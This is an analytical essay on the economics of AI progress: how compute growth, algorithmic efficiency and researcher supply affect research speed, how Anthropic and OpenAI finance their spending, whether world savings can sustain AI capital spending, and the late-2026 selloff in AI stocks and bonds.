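Combining this range with the supply elasticities in the previous section gives an estimate of how much faster research would go if the whole industry doubled its spending on compute. After a year, the industry would get about 15% more compute, and research would go 5–10% faster. After two or three years, it would get about 41% more, and research would go 12–26% faster. These estimates assume that labs keep using the same share of compute for research.

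### If compute grows more slowly

Over several years, researchers use up the easier ideas, so a lab may need more and more compute to keep improving at the same rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how AI progress would change if compute grew more slowly. Its measure of progress is *time horizon*, the time a skilled human needs for the tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The research organisation METR found that time horizons at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

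Whitfill and colleagues make four main assumptions:

1. The time horizon $Y$ depends only on the product $AC$, where $C$ is training compute and $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve at a rate $dA/dt \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$, where $E$ is the compute used for experiments. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much harder new ideas become to find, and $\lambda$ sets how much experiments help.
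3. Training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, $g$.
4. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially at steady rates in the past, and the relationship between them will continue.

The first assumption means that growth in the time horizon comes from growth in compute plus growth in efficiency:

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage rise in the time horizon when $AC$ rises by 1%. Dividing the second assumption by $A$ shows that $g_A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. That ratio is steady only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so $\lambda g_E = \beta g_A$. Algorithms therefore improve at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of experimental compute, and

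$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

Since $g_Y$ and $g$ were both steady, the ratio between them must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen.

To test part of this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. A single value of $\gamma$, about 0.45, fitted both families well over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute. At that value, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. This comparison supports the first assumption but can't test the second, that algorithms improve only as fast as experimental compute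 allows.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept to its earlier trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be longer, about seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later, after more years of slow growth. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than the seven-month doubling trend, so the forecast dates are already out of date, but the reason for the delay doesn't depend on them.

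In the paper, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50% if human researchers also contribute to better algorithms. But the largest models tested did slightly worse than a constant $\gamma$ predicts, and allowing for diminishing returns raises the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

The second assumption is the most disputable because it rules out self-sustaining improvement through software alone. Under that equation, a million brilliant AI researchers would add nothing without more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecast holds only until software progress can sustain itself, if it ever does.

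### If a lab lost nine tenths of its compute

A 2026 analysis estimated the effect of a sudden cut in compute, as opposed to slower growth, using a modified version of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI might automate its own development. The analysis compares two companies at the same level of capability. One keeps its current R&D compute but adds no more. The other loses 90% of its R&D compute, with the cut spread evenly across training, experiments and research agents.

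The analysis had to avoid two easy mistakes. A company that loses its chips keeps the models it has already trained, so dividing all its past training compute by ten would exaggerate the damage. But leaving past compute untouched and multiplying it by ever better algorithms would understate the damage, as though a new algorithm could improve a training run that ended years ago. The modified model instead applies each improvement only to later training:

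$$\frac{dX}{dt} = T \times S$$

$X$ is the effective compute built up in the company's best model, $T$ is the training compute the company uses per year, and $S$ is the efficiency of its software.

Right after the cut, progress is ten times slower. It then recovers partly, because better software makes each remaining operation more useful. If the loss of experiments and agents makes research effort $k$ times smaller, and new ideas get harder to find at the rate $\beta$, the lasting slowdown is

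$$N = k^{\,1/(1+\beta)} \times 10^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

The slowdown lies between $k$ and 10. With $k = 3.2$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, progress is about 5.7 times slower. The harder ideas are to find, the closer the slowdown gets to 10, because the company needs more software progress to make up for its missing hardware.

In simulations that drew parameters from the model's usual ranges, the median slowdown was about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Progress that would take one year with frozen compute would take about six years after the cut. If the cut came two years before AI could automate coding, the median slowdown was closer to fivefold. The sixfold slowdown corresponds to a research elasticity of about 0.8 (with a range of 0.5 to 0.9). This is higher than the budget estimates, partly because the cut also reduces the compute for training runs.

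The simulation probably understates the slowdown, because it treats all training as one continuous run. A real company sometimes has to train a new model from scratch, which is much harder with a tenth of the chips. Other errors could make the estimated slowdown too large or too small. The current rate of software progress is uncertain, and the estimate of how research responds to experimental compute comes from a poll of AI researchers. The simulation assumes that this response stays the same over a tenfold change in compute, which may not be true today.

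### Can better algorithms replace compute?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold a year for the main stage of training to tenfold for the whole development process.

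Training compute is growing about fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency is improving three- to tenfold a year, it accounts for roughly 40–60% of the growth in effective compute. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, AI would improve at about half its present pace. If algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, AI would improve much more slowly than that.

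Algorithmic progress could depend on compute because researchers need to run experiments to find better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labs can replace research compute with research labour. In their first model, the two are good substitutes, so AI systems doing research could speed up progress without many more chips. Their second model accounts for experiments having to get bigger as frontier models do. In that model, doubling research labour or compute without the other adds almost nothing to progress.

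The data on compute and wages are too poor to settle which economic model is right. The disagreement is about how well small experiments predict what will work in a large AI model. If they predict it well, a lab can test many more ideas on the same chips.

Another possibility is that labs can find new algorithms cheaply but need large training runs to benefit from them. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, found that algorithms had improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. An extreme version of this is

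$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $T$ is now the total compute in a training run. With $T = 100$, raising the efficiency $A$ from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Any further improvement in $A$ adds nothing until the lab has a bigger training run. In reality the limit is probably less sharp, but past algorithmic progress would still be a poor guide to what labs could do with a fixed number of chips.

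Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress may also come from better data. Labs can probably buy or generate more data for the later stages of training, such as practice tasks for agents, and money may increase the supply of that data faster than the supply of chips.

GPT-5 is consistent with both sides of the dispute. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, so better methods replaced some training compute. But OpenAI's total R&D compute was growing at the time, and developing those methods may have required it.

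### Researchers are slower to add than dollars

Higher pay can move an experienced researcher from one lab to another within weeks. But the total number of researchers, like the number of electricians, grows only as people finish their training or switch from other fields.

Even so, labs have expanded quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while Whitfill and colleagues use 1.6-fold for OpenAI. These counts include salespeople and managers, and are a poor measure of how many people can lead an important project.

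If labour has a weight of two thirds in research and compute one third, as in the OpenAI estimate, doubling compute alone raises research effort by 26%. Doubling the research staff alone would raise it by 59%, but that is much harder to do quickly. A lab that suddenly received a large sum of new money might double its compute in two years but add only 20% more researchers than it had planned, which would raise research effort by about 42%.

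With AI agents, a lab can buy research labour without hiring anyone. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. The median comes to more than $150,000 over 250 working days, about the cost of another employee in many professions.

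An agent's workday is worth less than a researcher's. More than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, and that would take a person four to eight hours, needed human intervention. People still decide what to work on and which results to pursue, and very little of what agents produce is high-level planning. Agents therefore relieve the shortage of programmers more than the shortage of people with good judgement about research. They also need chips, so a lab that replaces labour with agents becomes more dependent on compute.

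### When AI speeds up AI research

If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, progress could eventually accelerate without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. The supply of money would then matter much less, because a lab could keep speeding up with the compute it already had.

The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. To raise the score by one point through better algorithms, researchers must make them about 15% more efficient. In the past, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more research effort should eventually make algorithms about 15% more efficient. The feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least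 15% more productive.

The best available estimate is that each point of improvement in AI models raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude models made them about four times as productive in early 2026, whereas the benefit in early 2025 was close to zero. Claude models gained 16 points over roughly that period, and $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only engineers, who are one input to research. On this evidence, the loop was not yet strong enough.

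But the 9% is an average over a period when agents improved greatly, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Anthropic also tested how well its models choose the next step in a research project. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model chose better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

A loop below the threshold can still increase the effect of money. At 9%, one point of progress leads to a bit under 0.6 of another point, which leads to about 0.3 of another, and so on. If extra compute directly raised the score by one point, the total gain would eventually be about 2.3 points. If AI made researchers only twice as productive, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the total would be about 1.4 points. Both figures assume that labs can turn higher productivity into better algorithms without running short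 of compute for experiments.

That may be too optimistic. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human researchers, but it leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show whether those AI researchers would have enough chips to test their ideas. In the model, better technology makes AI labour cheaper and lets it do more tasks. Research needs all of its tasks done, so cheaper agents help less and less if some tasks still require people.

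Faster progress could also be temporary or limited to certain skills. If two steps in training cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. AI agents are best at work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster. That work can improve AI research without making AI equally good at law or management. Transformative AI requires this wider range of abilities, which may depend more on data and large training runs.

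## Whether AI revenue and the world's savings can sustain the spending

Better models attract paying customers, their payments fund more compute, and the added compute helps labs produce better models. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the "compute feedback loop". Revenue also attracts money from lenders and shareholders, so compute can grow faster than sales alone would allow.

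### When a lab can pay for its own growth

A company finances itself when its operating cash flow covers its spending on growth. It can keep doing so only if that cash flow grows at least as fast as the spending. Labs rent most of their compute, and operating cash flow is calculated after subtracting that rent. The figure to compare with compute spending is therefore the cash left after all other costs.

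Suppose each dollar spent on compute brings in $k$ dollars of such cash the following year, and investors provide a fraction $f$ of each year's compute budget. The lab's own cash has to cover the remaining $1-f$, so its spending grows each year by a factor of

$$g = \frac{k}{1-f}$$

With $k = 1.4$ and no outside money, spending grows by 40% a year. To quadruple its spending every year, the lab would need investors to provide 65% of the budget. The table shows three cases, each starting from $10 billion:

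| Year | Own cash only | One extra $10 billion in year 1 | Investors pay half of every budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 | $14 billion | $24 billion | $28 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $34 billion | $78 billion |
| 3 | $27 billion | $47 billion | $220 billion |

The single payment puts the lab about 1.6 years ahead of where it would have been, and the lead lasts because the lab reinvests what it earns. But this assumes that customers will buy 71% more AI at the same price and that compute doesn't get more expensive. If $k$ falls as the lab expands, the lead shrinks. Regular outside money has a much larger effect, but it requires investors to put in $110 billion a year by year 3. If they then stop, the lab can still afford its existing budget, but its growth drops from 180% a year to 40%.

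### What the labs' accounts show

Anthropic is close to paying its own way, while OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating result, second quarter | $1.0 billion profit | $10.1 billion loss |
| Operating result, third quarter | $0.6 billion loss | $10.9 billion loss |
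| Annualised revenue in October | $81 billion | About $50 billion |
| Yearly growth in compute spending | 4 times | 3 times |

The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures from its filings. OpenAI gave its results to investors, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays press accounts of them. Epoch AI estimated the growth in compute spending in November.

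Anthropic's compute costs equaled 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The share rose slightly in the third quarter, to about 58%.

Anthropic returned to a loss mainly because it rented $5 billion of compute at short notice and recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Compute rented at short notice costs much more than capacity under the company's long contracts. Without the non-cash charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its total compute bill for the quarter was nearly $10 billion, but some reports put it at $5 billion, probably because they mistook the short-notice rental for the whole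 bill.

Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion over nine months is a poor guide to its cash needs. About $94 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which become more valuable to their holders as the company's valuation rises.

The trend in compute spending, fourfold growth a year, is about 41% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 140% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. In October, its annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, which is nearly the same pace as in the third quarter. So revenue was still growing faster than the trend in compute spending, but now only slightly.

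Anthropic has also used little of its investors' money. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. thezvi puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion. Anthropic may therefore be nearly self-financing, but it rents data centres that other companies borrowed to build. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that if those companies lose access to finance, or have to pay more for it, capacity may cost more, arrive late or never arrive.

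Anthropic's sales must keep growing to cover its future contract payments. It has committed to spend about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. The rest averages about $116 billion a year, more than October's annual sales rate of $81 billion. If compute and infrastructure keep taking 58% of revenue, Anthropic needs sales of about $200 billion a year, roughly two and a half times October's rate. On its recent trend, it could reach that within a year or so.

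OpenAI is much further from financing itself. In the third quarter it spent $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second, because revenue grew by about 49% and costs by about 24%. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would break even in about a year, after losing another $28 billion. However, over the past year its revenue grew no faster than its compute spending. Revenue only "nearly tripled", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). If revenue and costs both tripled over the next year, the gap between them would triple too, and OpenAI would lose about $91 billion over that year.

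OpenAI raised $137 billion in its two 2026 rounds, so it could probably survive the next year even in the worse case, but it would then need much more money. These projections use operating losses to approximate cash burn, though the two can differ because of non-cash costs and the timing of payments.

Most of these numbers are unaudited. An auditor has to check the annual accounts in a US prospectus, but not the quarterly results, so Anthropic's 2026 figures are a little less trustworthy than its 2025 figures. OpenAI's results reached the press through people who had seen an investor presentation, and the $10.9 billion loss is an adjusted figure that leaves out some costs. Annualised revenue is the least reliable because it scales a recent period up to a full year, and each company chooses its own method. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that OpenAI's October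 figure was $20 billion lower than the one it had given investors a month before.

The two labs also count sales differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison, and its compute bill look smaller as a share of revenue.

### How long revenue can keep multiplying

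The two labs' combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. By August 2026, it had grown by another factor of 3.5, from $30 billion to $105 billion. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in sales very rarely grow by even 100% a year, as You and Bye point out.

Revenue growth already shows signs of slowing. Anthropic's $81 billion and OpenAI's roughly $50 billion in October add up to only a quarter more than the August total. At that pace, revenue would multiply by two or three in a year, compared with an annual rate of 7.5 times between January and August. The dates and definitions are too loose for a precise estimate, but at that pace revenue would be growing more slowly than the two labs' compute spending.

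How long the growth lasts depends partly on its cause. Revenue can rise because models improve or because more people start using existing models, which economists call *diffusion*. Diffusion would continue for a while even if progress stopped, and then run out of new customers. OpenAI saw a similar slowdown after it launched ChatGPT, when its sales grew more than tenfold and then threefold the following year. You and Bye consider it possible that coding agents caused a similar burst of growth in 2026. Further bursts would require AI to become useful for other kinds of work.

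Anthropic's existing customers seem to account for most of its growth. For every $100 they spent a year earlier, the same customers now spend about $900, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold, which suggests that roughly 70% of it comes from organisations that were customers a year ago. These customers clearly find the product useful, but they can't keep increasing their AI budgets ninefold every year. If AI made up 0.5% of a business's costs today, it would make up 40% after two more years at that rate.

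Price cuts can also reduce revenue. In October, OpenAI introduced a model at half the price of two of its other models. So far, customers have responded to lower costs by using much more AI. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) calls this a classic case of the *Jevons paradox*, in which greater efficiency raises total consumption. This can continue only while customers have enough valuable tasks left to automate.

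If revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye present this as a naive extrapolation and conclude that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

### When AI spending would outgrow the world's savings

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned up to $725 billion of capex in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, their capex would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029.

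To put these sums in proportion, assume that the world economy produces $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year in dollars, and that the world saves a quarter of its income. These are round numbers, but the result doesn't depend much on them:

| Year | Capex on the 2025–26 trend | Share of world output | Share of world saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% | 4% |
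| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% | 7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 2.9% | 12% |
| 2031 | $12.5 trillion | 8% | 33% |
| 2033 | $39 trillion | 23% | 93% |

This extrapolation is meant to find when the trend has to slow, not to forecast spending. The trend has to slow well before the money runs out. In 2027, the four companies' capex would grow by about $560 billion and the world's yearly saving by $1.5 trillion, leaving room for both AI and other investment to grow. In 2029, capex would grow by $1.74 trillion and saving by only $1.65 trillion. Other investment, such as housing, roads and ordinary factories, would then have to shrink in dollar terms unless people saved a larger share of their income.

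The limit may come sooner than that. Epoch AI estimates that industry-wide AI capex was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of US output. Starting from this higher total makes every date in the table about seven months earlier. Much of the world's saving is also needed to replace worn-out buildings and machines, and some countries restrict how much their citizens can invest abroad.

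Faster economic growth could, however, increase the saving available to fund AI. If AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year instead of 5%, world saving would be about $46 trillion in 2029, and AI capex would take 9% of it instead of 12%. The difference is small at first because the effect of faster growth takes years to build up, while capex on this trend nearly doubles every year. Growth would have to accelerate soon for world saving to sustain the trend past 2030.

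The companies would also need customers. If the trend continues, their capex from 2025 to 2029 will total $8.7 trillion. If two thirds of that bought chips that last five years and the rest bought buildings that last twenty, the assets would lose about $1.3 trillion of value a year. That is nearly seven times the generative AI market's current annual revenue, which is approaching $200 billion. Some of the equipment also brings in revenue from other uses, such as choosing which ads to show, but its owners have to pay for power and staff and will want a return. AI revenue could grow sevenfold by 2030 even if it grew much more slowly than it does today, so the spending up to 2029 is not obviously unaffordable.

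Analysts expect spending growth to slow somewhat. Their forecasts for 2027 average about $1.13 trillion for five hyperscalers, whereas the trend implies $1.28 trillion for only four.

### Does AI borrowing crowd out other investment?

Interest rates balance the supply of savings with the demand for them. When AI companies want to borrow more, rates tend to rise. Some people then save more, and some other borrowers cancel planned investments. Economists call these cancellations *crowding out*.

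Let $a$ be the extra saving that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would bring about, and $b$ the investment by others that it would discourage. If AI companies want to borrow an additional $D$, interest rates rise by

$$\Delta r = \frac{D}{a+b}$$

and other investment falls by $b\,\Delta r$. Suppose $a$ is $0.5 trillion and $b$ is $1.5 trillion. The four companies' capex was due to rise by $315 billion in 2026. If they had to borrow all of it, rates would rise by 0.16 percentage points, and other investment would fall by $236 billion. They paid for much of it from their own cash, but that makes less difference than it might seem. A company that spends its cash on data centres can't deposit it, lend it or return it to shareholders, who might have invested it elsewhere.

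An effect of 0.16 points would be hard to detect, because inflation, government deficits and central banks move rates by more than that in a typical year. Bond yields rose in the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) lists higher borrowing costs among the reasons for investors' caution but doesn't attribute the rise to AI borrowing.

The corporate bond market shows little sign so far that AI companies are crowding out other borrowers. Other companies borrowed about as much in 2026 as in 2025, and spreads widened more for hyperscalers than for other strong borrowers, whereas a general shortage of savings should have raised rates for everyone. Still, bond sales alone can't rule out that other companies would have borrowed more if AI companies had borrowed less.

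Crowding out may be more advanced in the stock market. Just before Anthropic's debut, companies had raised $165 billion from listings on US exchanges in 2026, about half of it by SpaceX, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn*. Anthropic's sale raised $93.5 billion. *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reports that many other companies had postponed their listings to 2027. Unsettled markets could explain the delays just as well, but AI companies' share sales were competing for the same investors' money, and Meta was also seeking up to $95 billion from new shares.

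As the shortages of memory and electricians show, AI can also displace other investment without any change in interest rates.

### Why expecting transformative AI could raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that people would save less if they expected transformative AI soon, which could lower the ceiling on savings. People who expect AI to make everyone much richer have less reason to give up spending now, and people who expect it to kill everyone have no reason to save for old age. Less saving and more demand for borrowing would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation).

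A simple version of the standard theory gives

$$r \approx \rho + \gamma g + p$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the growth they expect in their consumption, and $p$ is the yearly chance of an event after which money no longer matters. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer.

With $\rho = 1\%$, $\gamma = 1$ and no risk of disaster, the real interest rate is 3% if expected growth is 2% a year, and 11% if expected growth is 10%. If investors were sure that growth would jump from 2% to 10% in ten years, a 30-year bond would have to pay an average of about 8.3% a year today. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add one percentage point.

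Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were far below that when Chow and colleagues made the argument. They thought either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Others have questioned the link between AI and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". An economy can grow by making more of the same goods or by inventing new ones. People have little reason to save for a tenth television, but they might save a great deal for a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to their lives, even if they expect to be rich when it becomes available.

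Uncertainty could also push interest rates down. Someone who thinks AI might either double her income or take her job may save more in case she loses the job, even if her expected income rises. And people who see a risk of extinction won't necessarily spend their savings, since they will still need the money if they survive.

Competition for wealth could have the opposite effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which richer households will control more of the AI labour that replaces human workers. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before the technology arrives, compared with about 3% without this competition. Households also accept lower returns on productive capital, because owning it gives them a larger share of the future economy. Loans could therefore become expensive while money for shares in AI companies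 remained plentiful.

### What bond markets have done so far

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, tested whether news about AI affects interest rates. They measured how yields on US government bonds changed around 15 major model releases by five labs in 2023 and 2024, from fifteen trading days before each release to fifteen days after it. Long-term yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points. Yields on inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds moved similarly.

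The theory predicts that yields would have risen if the releases had made investors expect transformative AI sooner. They fell instead, and Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the fall is equivalent to a drop of about 0.13 percentage points in $p$, or $0.13/\gamma$ points in expected yearly growth. Investors may have concluded that AI was less likely to cause a disaster, that it would add less to growth, or both. In the model, extinction and unlimited abundance affect bond prices in the same way, because an investor has no use for a bond after either.

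The result is suggestive, but it rests on only 15 events, and other news also moves bond yields over thirty trading days. Three of the releases came in November and early December 2023, when yields were falling sharply as investors began to expect the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. The researchers checked their results against other possible dates, which assumes that release dates are effectively random, but releases close together share much of the same economic news.

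Later rises in yields are also hard to interpret, because AI borrowing, inflation, government deficits and expectations of fast growth can all push yields up. The rise in autumn 2026 therefore doesn't mean that investors had started to expect transformative AI.

### How much dearer capital would slow AI

If Chow and colleagues are right, capital could become more expensive as transformative AI approaches and more investors expect it. The effect would differ greatly between chips and the factories that make them.

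Suppose real interest rates rise from 3% to 11%. A borrower who repays a loan for chips in equal instalments over five years has to pay about 24% more each year. For a power plant or building with a twenty-year loan, the yearly payment rises by 87%:

| Loan for $1 billion | Yearly payment at 3% | Yearly payment at 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, repaid over 5 years | $218 million | $271 million |
| Power plant, repaid over 20 years | $67 million | $126 million |

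High rates would therefore do the most damage to long-lived projects such as power plants, transmission lines and chip factories, which are also needed to relieve the shortages that limit compute. At a rate of 11%, a lab might still be able to afford chips, but there might be too few factories to make them.

But interest rates would be rising because investors expected AI to be extraordinarily productive. An AI company that expected to earn 30% a year on a new data centre would still borrow at 11% to build it, while a property developer who expected to earn 6% would not. AI companies could then take a larger share of the world's savings even as the total shrank. The main exceptions would be AI companies that investors doubted would keep much of the profit. If AI made the whole economy grow quickly but competition between labs kept prices close to costs, the labs would pay higher interest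 rates without earning higher returns.

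## What happens when investors pull back

In the autumn of 2026, investors became much less willing to finance some AI companies, while other companies raised record sums. This is the best recent test of what a loss of funding does to AI, but it is incomplete because data centres take about two years to build.

### The selloff of October to December 2026

Smaller companies ran into trouble first. Goswami (2026, *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*) reported on 22 September that several had postponed their stock market listings, while the largest AI shares were holding up. Worldwide sales of AI-related debt also fell, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026, *AI*).

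Rising interest rates were one cause. The Business Times reported in *Market sell-off, rising rates test AI data centre deal boom* (2026) that the yield on ten-year US government bonds had just had its sharpest quarterly rise this century. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce what investors will pay today for profits that are years away.

More companies shelved their listings over the next two months:

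| Company | Business | Planned sale | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oura | Smart rings | Up to $2.2 billion | Postponed on 29 September |
| Firmus | Data centres in Australia | About $5 billion | Withdrawn on 9 October |
| AirTrunk | Property trust for data centres | About $1.5 billion | Paused on 13 October, now planned for 2027 |
| Solidigm | Data storage | Not published | Dropped on 22 October |
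| DayOne | Data centres in Asia | Up to $5 billion | Paused by 20 November |

Firmus did not complete its listing even though it had Nvidia among its owners and OpenAI and Meta among its customers, according to Huxiu's *AI公司的IPO，开始集体踩刹车了* (2026). It was operating only 42 megawatts, less than 5% of its one-gigawatt target, and could have owed $30 billion by the time it built the rest. Oura had orders for about four times the shares it was selling but still couldn't agree on a price with investors.

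The Nasdaq Composite index closed at a record on 6 October 2026, and chip shares began falling within days. The worst day was 5 November, after the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections raised fears of tighter limits on data centres. The index fell 5.5%, leaving it nearly 12% below its record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Nvidia lost 9% that day. CoreWeave and Nebius, two *neoclouds* (newer companies that rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them), had lost at least half their value in a month.

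Prices then partly recovered. CNA's *Nvidia and other AI stocks recover more of their losses* (2026) reported that by 1 December the S&P 500 index of large US companies was 5.3% below its record, after falling more than 11%. Nvidia was still 34% below its October high. Anthropic's shares, which had briefly dropped below their listing price of $83, were back above $110, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). That report attributes November's fall to worries about circular financing, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and the elections. Only the first is about whether AI spending will pay off.

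### Which borrowers had to pay more

Bond investors distinguished sharply between borrowers. Reuters analysed 110 AI-related bonds that mature between 2029 and 2033, in a report CNA carried on 2 December. Over three months, spreads widened by these amounts:

| Borrower | Rise in spread (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (median) | 15 |
| Major cloud companies, including Oracle (median) | 18 |
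| Chipmakers (median) | 30 |
| Black Pearl Compute, which leases a data centre to Amazon | 61 |
| Data-centre projects (median) | 118 |
| Oracle (median) | 178 |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, leased to CoreWeave | 290 |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds (median) | 557 |

Companies with large profits from other businesses were barely affected when investors pulled back. Oracle has similar customers but much more debt relative to the cash it generates. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which give lenders no claim on particular chips or buildings, yielded about 17.5%.

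A promise from a strong company helped only partly. Black Pearl's spread widened about four times as much as the largest companies' did, even though its tenant is Amazon. Black Pearl's investors also depend on the building and would find its bonds harder to resell. Guarantees seem to have affected the companies that gave them, too. Broadcom, which backs Anthropic's leases, had the highest median spread of the five chipmakers in the analysis, at 123 basis points.

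Higher interest rates alone would stop few projects that already have customers. If a developer borrowed the full $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, a rate 1.18 percentage points higher would add about $450 million a year, or 5% of the site's yearly cost. A rate 5.57 points higher would add 25%, which could wipe out the profit. A refusal to lend matters more than either increase, since a project can't proceed without the money.

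QTS, a data-centre operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone, tried to borrow $800 million privately in late October but had arranged only $300 million by mid-November, despite its investment-grade rating. Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives two reasons. Some investors had already bought QTS debt several times and couldn't buy more, and Blackstone refused to pay the higher yield that others wanted. QTS meant to use the money to replace existing bank loans, so the failed sale didn't reduce funding for construction. But banks that have to keep old loans have less room to make new ones. The same article says that lenders were also stuck with a temporary loan for an Anthropic data centre in Texas.

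### The money that was still available

On 20 November, near the end of a very bad month for technology shares, Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced $44 billion of debt to buy Nvidia chips for SpaceX, almost twice the world's total AI-related debt sales in September. Investors ordered more debt than was on offer, and the sellers enlarged the deal, according to CNA's *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing*. The arrangement works much like Anthropic's chip leases, and SpaceX's lease starts when the chips arrive in the first half of 2027. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) put the possible total higher.

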